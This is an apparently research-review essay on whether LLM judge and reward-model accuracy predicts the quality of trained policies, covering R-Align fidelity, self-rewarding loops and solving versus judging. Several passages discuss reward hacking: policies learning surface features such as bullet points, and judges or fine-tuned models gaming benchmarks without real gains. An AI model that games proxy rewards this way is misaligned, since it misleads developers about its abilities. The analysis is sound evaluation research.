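*R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared two generative reward models with almost identical accuracy. RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B scored 74.7% and 74.1% on HelpSteer3, 88.5% and 87.9% on RewardBench 2, and 65.1% and 65.2% on PPE's human votes. The researchers used each to train a Qwen3-8B policy with the same settings. The reward model's ratings rose steadily in both runs. But on separate tests of general ability, science and mathematics, coding, and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving while the one trained with RRM-32B collapsed.

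To explain the difference, Lai and colleagues looked at the reasons the two judges gave. In one example, a user describes freezing during a presentation. One answer is sympathetic and includes a bulleted list, while the other is clinical and tells the user to practise more. A judge that prefers the first answer for its bullet points has given the right verdict for the wrong reason. A policy trained on such verdicts could learn to write bullet points without becoming more sympathetic.

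Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness and measure it as the share of correct verdicts whose stated reasons don't match a reference explanation. The fidelity score counts a verdict only if both the choice and the reasons are right:

$$\text{fidelity} = \text{accuracy} \times (1 - \text{spurious correctness})$$

On HelpSteer3, RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B differed in accuracy by less than one point, but 59.0% of RRM-32B's correct verdicts had unsound reasons, compared with 40.0% of Qwen3-14B's. Their fidelity scores were therefore 30.6% and 44.5%. Lai and colleagues report that fidelity predicts the outcome of training better than accuracy alone.

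They also fine-tuned Qwen3-14B in two ways. One method rewarded every correct verdict. The other, their own R-Align method, rewarded a correct verdict only if the reasons also matched the reference.

| Benchmark and measure | Qwen3-14B | Rewarded for verdicts | Rewarded for verdicts and reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3, accuracy | 74.1% | 75.5% | 76.3% |
| HelpSteer3, fidelity | 44.5% | 40.1% | 54.0% |
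| RewardBench 2, accuracy | 87.9% | 88.1% | 92.0% |
| RewardBench 2, fidelity | 70.2% | 62.5% | 78.5% |
| PPE human votes, accuracy | 65.2% | 65.7% | 65.7% |
| PPE human votes, fidelity | 41.1% | 35.6% | 48.1% |

Training on verdicts alone raised accuracy slightly on all three benchmarks but lowered fidelity by 4 to 8 points. Judged by accuracy alone, this would have looked like a small improvement. For the smaller Qwen3-8B, however, the same training raised fidelity slightly on two of the three benchmarks.

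The fidelity score depends heavily on Gemini-3-Pro. This model wrote the reference explanations for both the benchmark and R-Align's training data, and in the benchmark it also decided whether other judges' reasons matched them. Its own spurious correctness on RewardBench 2 was 1.7%, the lowest of any model tested, perhaps partly because it graded its own explanations against references it had also written. Lai and colleagues checked its matching decisions against human annotators, but some of R-Align's higher fidelity may come from learning to write explanations like Gemini's.

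The policy results are stronger evidence because they don't depend on matching Gemini's explanations. Lai and colleagues report that reward models trained with R-Align produced better policies than the baselines did in all four test areas. The comparison between RRM-32B and Qwen3-14B is less conclusive because it involves only two judges, and Qwen3-14B comes from the same model family as the policy, which might have helped it.

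A judge's stated reasons may also differ from the features that determined its verdict. The policy receives only the verdict as its reward, so a judge that bases its verdict on sympathy would do no harm even if its explanation cited bullet points. But if a judge bases its verdict on bullet points and writes a good explanation, it would pass the fidelity test and could still train the policy to favor bullet points over sympathy.

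### Graded rewards and yes-or-no verdicts

In a later experiment, Xie and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy to meet written criteria for science answers. The rewards came either from their classifier, built on a 1.7B model, or from an 8B judge that wrote a verdict on each criterion. Training with the classifier raised the policy's score from 0.232 to 0.643. Training with the 8B judge raised it to 0.594, and the rewards took 10.7 times as long to compute.

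The more accurate judge trained the better policy here. In the static test, the classifier scored 0.835 for agreement with GPT-4o's labels, compared with 0.609 for the 8B judge's written verdicts. Despite that 23-point gap in agreement, the policy trained with the classifier scored only five points higher than the one trained with the written verdicts.

Even that five-point lead may not come entirely from accuracy. The classifier returned a probability for each criterion, while the 8B judge answered yes or no. If two answers each meet five of seven equally weighted criteria, yes-or-no verdicts give both a reward of 0.71, while probabilities can give a higher reward to the answer that meets the criteria more clearly. When every answer in a group gets the same reward, that prompt gives GRPO no training signal. Training another policy with the classifier's probabilities rounded to yes or no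 would show how much the finer scale contributed.

### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things under the same question.

| Study | Reward models compared | Training method | What differed between them | Accuracy and policy quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues | 10 | PPO | Share of reversed labels | Rank correlation 0.61 |
| Frick and colleagues | 9 | DPO | Developer, size, base model and data | Correlation 0.77 for the best measures |
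| Razin and colleagues | 6 | RLOO | Source of training answers, size of margins | Correlation −0.28 on the policy's answers |
| Malik and colleagues | 17 | PPO | Base model, data, training settings | Rough signal among weak models only |
| Lai and colleagues | 2 | Reinforcement learning | Two published judges | Equal accuracy, opposite outcomes |
| Xie and colleagues | 2 | GRPO | Model size and form of the reward | The more accurate judge did better |

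Much of the disagreement comes from the range of reward models compared. Across all 17 of Malik and colleagues' runs, the correlation between the reward model's benchmark score and the policy's average score after PPO is 0.72. Without the three reward models trained on reversed labels, it is −0.72, because the Llama-based models have the highest benchmark scores of those remaining and produce the worst policies. Among the nine that shared the policy's lineage and training prompts, it is −0.26, indistinguishable from zero with so few models. A researcher could therefore conclude from the same experiment that accuracy helps, makes no difference, or does harm, depending on which runs they include.

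Wen and colleagues avoided the lineage problem by building the policies and reward models from the same Llama model, so their positive correlation is best read as the effect of reducing random label errors while holding everything else constant. Fine-tuning a reward model on cleaner labels for the same policy is a similar change. Replacing it with a higher-scoring reward model from another developer is closer to the case in which Malik and colleagues saw the benefit of PPO almost disappear.

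All of these studies are also small. With nine reward models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant, and with six it has to exceed 0.81. A study would need about 29 reward models to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Each reward model would require at least one full training run, and preferably several. Razin and colleagues averaged three runs for every reward model in their main experiment.

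Malik and colleagues recommend that developers choosing a reward model for PPO copy the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model instead of using the model itself. The developer would apply the same data and settings to a base model from the policy's lineage. This advice fits their 17 runs, but it assumes that a recipe's advantage will carry over to a new base model.

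## Does better judging show that the fine-tuned model itself is better?

Judgment accuracy measures only how well a model judges existing answers. A gain therefore doesn't directly support the broadest claim based on it, that the fine-tuned model has become more capable or better aligned as a whole, because that claim is about the answers the model writes.

A model that judges answers better is plausibly also better at producing them. If it checks whether 17 × 24 is 408 by working out the product, it could also have answered the question itself. But a model that can't multiply could still reject 407 by noticing that 24 is even, so the product must be even.

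### Models that learn from their own verdicts

Self-rewarding training relies on a connection between how well a model judges answers and how well it writes them. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) had one model write several answers to each prompt and score them out of 5. They trained it with DPO to prefer its highest-scoring answer to its lowest-scoring one, then repeated the process with the new model. If each round also improves the model's judging, the next round has better training data.

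"Self-Rewarding Language Models" trained all its models from Llama 2 70B. A baseline model learned from 3,200 human-written answers, and a model called M1 learned from the same answers plus 1,630 examples of judging. M2 and M3 came from further rounds of training on answers the models had scored themselves, with no new judging examples. The paper measured judging accuracy against human rankings of answers in Open Assistant, a public dataset, and used GPT-4 to grade the models' own answers.

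| Model | Pairs ordered as people ranked them | Rank correlation with people | MT-Bench score for answers | Win rate against GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 65.1% | 0.253 | 6.85 | – |
| M1 | 78.7% | 0.279 | 6.78 | 9.9% |
| M2 | 80.4% | 0.331 | 7.01 | 15.4% |
| M3 | 81.7% | 0.349 | 7.25 | 20.4% |

Judging and answering both improved from M1 to M3, but the size of the judging gain poorly predicted the size of the answering gain. Adding the judging examples raised judging accuracy by 13.6 points but left the answers about as good as before. In a direct comparison on 256 prompts, M1 won 30.5% and the baseline won 30.9%, though a test of that size could miss a difference of several points. From M1 to M3, judging accuracy rose by only 3.0 points while the win rate doubled.

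The rank correlation rose more in the later rounds than when the judging examples were added, so the two measures differ on when judging improved most. The number of answers in the test suggests that it had only about 190 prompts, so the smaller changes may be due to chance. The choice of judging prompt mattered more than any of the training. With a different one, the baseline's accuracy was 26.6% instead of 65.1%.

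From M1 to M3, scores fell on four of five knowledge and reasoning benchmarks, so GPT-4's preference for the later models did not reflect a general rise in ability. The average answer also more than doubled in length, which may have influenced GPT-4. In a small blind comparison, Yuan and colleagues also preferred the later models' answers.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds judge training to the loop. Llama 3 8B Instruct also compares pairs of its own judgments and learns to prefer the better one. The first two rounds train both judging and answering, and the last two train only answering.

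| Model | Agreement with human rankings | Agreement with GPT-4 | Win rate, adjusted for length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 62.8% | 56.0% | 22.9% |
| After initial judge training | 63.2% | 51.5% | 25.5% |
| Round 1 | 57.7% | 56.5% | 27.9% |
| Round 2 | 66.6% | 55.1% | 32.7% |
| Round 3 | 63.4% | 58.6% | 35.5% |
| Round 4 | 63.0% | 57.4% | 39.4% |

The win rate rose by 16.5 points, but agreement with people was almost the same at the end as at the start. Agreement with GPT-4 rose by 1.5 points, or two or three of the 170 pairs. It rose more, from 55.8% to 64.5%, in a test where each model judged seven answers and GPT-4 checked its choice of best and worst, so the models were tested on different pairs. Judge training also raised the average score the model gave from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of 5 in two rounds, which left less room to separate good answers from very good ones.

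Later studies of such loops report gains in judging, but only some are relevant to whether the model also answers better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) found that as a model got better at mathematics, it also got better at judging the steps of a solution, without new judging examples. *Self-Improving VLM Judges Without Human Annotations* (2025) trained a judge of answers about images for four rounds. The judge improved by 10% on average in the first round and about 3% in each later one, but these figures measure only judging. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) gives theoretical guarantees for a loop whose reward is the log-probability the model assigns to its own answer. The model gives no verdicts in that loop, so the guarantees don't support using judgment accuracy as evidence of ability.

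### The case for judging as a proxy

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, tested whether models that judge well also answer well. They use "alignment" to mean following instructions and giving helpful, high-quality answers. GPT-4o compared the answers of 15 chat models with those of a GPT-4 baseline. The 15 models then judged the same pairs of answers and were scored on how often they agreed with GPT-4o, corrected for chance.

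The rankings for answering and judging correlated at 0.839 on AlpacaEval, a general chat benchmark, and at 0.971 on Arena-Hard, which has harder, more technical prompts. These figures depend on the reference labels. Liu and colleagues discarded more than half of the pairs because GPT-4o changed its verdict when the answers swapped places. Without this filter, the correlations fell to 0.743 and 0.793. They were generally lower still when a weaker model supplied the labels.

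GPT-4o's preferences could have raised both scores for models that resemble it, so a comparison with human votes is more informative. Across 23 models, judging scores correlated with the Chatbot Arena ranking at 0.856 when the labels came from GPT-4o and at 0.885 when they came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. IFEval, which uses a program to check whether models' written answers follow instructions, had a higher correlation on its own, 0.919. Averaging the judging and IFEval ranks gave a correlation of 0.946.

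The 23 models range from Gemma 2 2B to Llama 3.1 405B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and general strength probably accounts for much of the agreement. Among the top 11 models in Chatbot Arena, the correlation falls to about 0.42 for GPT-4o's labels and about 0.35 for IFEval, so neither test is much use for separating models of similar strength.

All 23 are general chat models. Their judging improved as a by-product of training that also improved their answers, whereas fine-tuning on verdicts can raise the judging score directly. Liu and colleagues warn that such fine-tuning could raise a model's rank on their benchmark without meaningfully improving its alignment. They recommend adding IFEval, which they say would reduce the risk but not remove it.

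### Solving and judging the same questions

Tan and colleagues had four models solve the questions behind JudgeBench's pairs as well as judge the answers. Llama's published solving scores for mathematics and reasoning appear to be swapped, since neither score is possible with the number of questions in its category. The table swaps them back.

| Model | Overall, solving | Overall, judging | Coding, solving | Coding, judging | Mathematics, solving | Mathematics, judging |
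|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.6% | 56.6% | 73.8% | 59.5% | 58.9% | 75.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.6% | 64.3% | 88.1% | 64.3% | 60.7% | 66.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57.7% | 56.9% | 66.7% | 50.0% | 67.9% | 69.6% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 40.3% | 47.1% | 64.3% | 26.2% | 37.5% | 64.3% |

The models' overall scores for solving problems and judging answers are close, and Tan and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are highly correlated. However, the scores differ more within individual subjects. Gemini solved 64% of the coding questions, but its accuracy in judging the answers was close to the 25% expected from guessing. In mathematics, Gemini judged nearly as well as Claude but solved far fewer problems. The coding and mathematics sets have only 42 and 56 questions, so the exact gaps are uncertain, but all four models were better at solving coding questions than at judging the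 answers.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, prove that a model can learn to judge without learning to answer. They score answers as RewardBench does for DPO models, by how much training has raised each answer's probability. To rank every correct answer above every incorrect one by a margin *δ*, the trained model needs no more than

$$\pi(\text{correct} \mid x) \le \pi_{\text{start}}(\text{correct} \mid x)\, e^{\delta/\beta}$$

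where *π* is a model's probability of giving a correct answer and *β* is a constant that scales the scores. Suppose the starting model answers correctly once in a million attempts. Training doubles the probability of every correct answer and slightly lowers that of every wrong one. The trained model now judges perfectly, but it still answers correctly only twice in a million attempts.

Razin and colleagues got a similar result in practice when they trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, to recognise routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. It judged 99.3% of the test pairs correctly but could not produce a single valid route. They chose this puzzle because checking a route is much easier than finding one, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions.

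Models can also be better at verifying facts than at stating them. *The Future of Facts* (2026) describes teaching invented facts to models from four families, in two sizes each. The models could reliably verify the facts before they could state them, and further training on other material harmed their ability to state facts more than their ability to verify them. After a fact was updated, some models accepted both the old answer and the new one.

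### When training to judge does improve answers

The best evidence that better judging indicates a better model comes from mathematics. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained three Qwen2.5 models in two ways, one rewarding correct solutions and the other rewarding only correct verdicts on the model's own solutions. The solving scores are averages over six benchmarks, and the verifying scores measure verdicts on another model's solutions.

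| Model size | Solving, trained to solve | Solving, trained to verify | Verifying, untrained | Verifying, trained to solve | Verifying, trained to verify |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 20.2% | 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3B | 28.5% | 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7B | 38.9% | 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Models trained only on verification solved problems about as well as models trained on solving. Training on solving, however, lowered the 3B model's verification score and barely changed the 1.5B model's.

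Several features of this training probably helped. A program supplied the labels, and each batch had equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so approving everything gave no advantage. The models could also reason before giving a verdict, and the reasoning that exposes an error in a solution is often also needed to solve the problem. A judge trained to output "A" or "B" for pairs of chat answers gets much less practice at such reasoning.

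Yuan and colleagues' judging examples also included written reasoning. Adding these examples raised the model's score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 50.7% to 60.3%, but its chat answers did not improve. Scores on the other four benchmarks changed by less than two points.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) makes the broader claim that a small amount of judging data greatly improves general ability. Its evidence is that Qwen2.5-32B-Base, after being trained to judge, performed about as well as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on tests of knowledge, mathematics and chat. But the pretrained model already had much of this knowledge, and almost any training in following instructions might have made that knowledge easier to use. Training the same model on an equal amount of ordinary question-and-answer data would show whether the judging data helped more than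 ordinary data does.

### Two models with the same gain

Suppose a chat model judges 400 pairs of answers and gives 280 correct verdicts, 70 wrong ones and 50 that the scoring program can't read. A developer fine-tunes two copies of the model on different data. One learns to check answers more carefully but still produces 50 unreadable verdicts. The other learns only the output format.

| Measurement | Before fine-tuning | Learned to check | Learned the format |
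|---|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts on all 400 pairs | 280 (70%) | 320 (80%) | 320 (80%) |
| Correct verdicts on the 350 pairs readable before | 280 (80%) | 320 (91%) | 280 (80%) |
| New questions answered correctly | 50% | 50% or more | 50% |

Both copies gain ten points, but they differ in accuracy on the pairs where all three models gave readable verdicts, which in this example are the 350 pairs in the second row. Only the copy that learned to check improved on those pairs.

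That measurement doesn't show whether either copy writes better answers. The copy that learned to check may have improved at answering, like the models in Chen and colleagues' experiment, or it may not have improved, like Pythia-1B. To find out, the developer has to give all three models new questions and have people or a checking program grade the answers. If the training mixed judging examples with other data, the comparison should include a model trained on the other data alone, as Yuan and colleagues' baseline was.

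Testing both skills on the same questions can also show whether they are linked. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) proposes recording three things for each question: whether the model answers it correctly (*G*), whether it judges another answer to it correctly (*J*), and whether that other answer is right (*A*). The partial correlation removes the influence of *A*:

$$r_{GJ\cdot A} = \frac{r_{GJ} - r_{GA}\,r_{JA}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{GA}^2)(1-r_{JA}^2)}}$$

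Suppose a lenient judge approves most answers, so its verdicts are usually right when the answer is right (*r_JA* = 0.8). Easy questions tend to have right answers, and the model tends to solve them too (*r_GA* = 0.5). Answering and judging might then have a correlation of 0.4 even with no direct link between the skills. Since 0.5 × 0.8 is also 0.4, the partial correlation, which controls for whether the judged answer is right, is zero.

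Claims about safety also need a direct test, because a model can learn to pick the refusal in a pair of answers and still comply when a user makes the same dangerous request. Yuan and colleagues left safety testing to future work, so the gains in their loop are not evidence of safer behaviour. To show that fine-tuning made a model safer, a developer has to measure how often it complies with dangerous requests and refuses harmless ones, both before and after fine-tuning.
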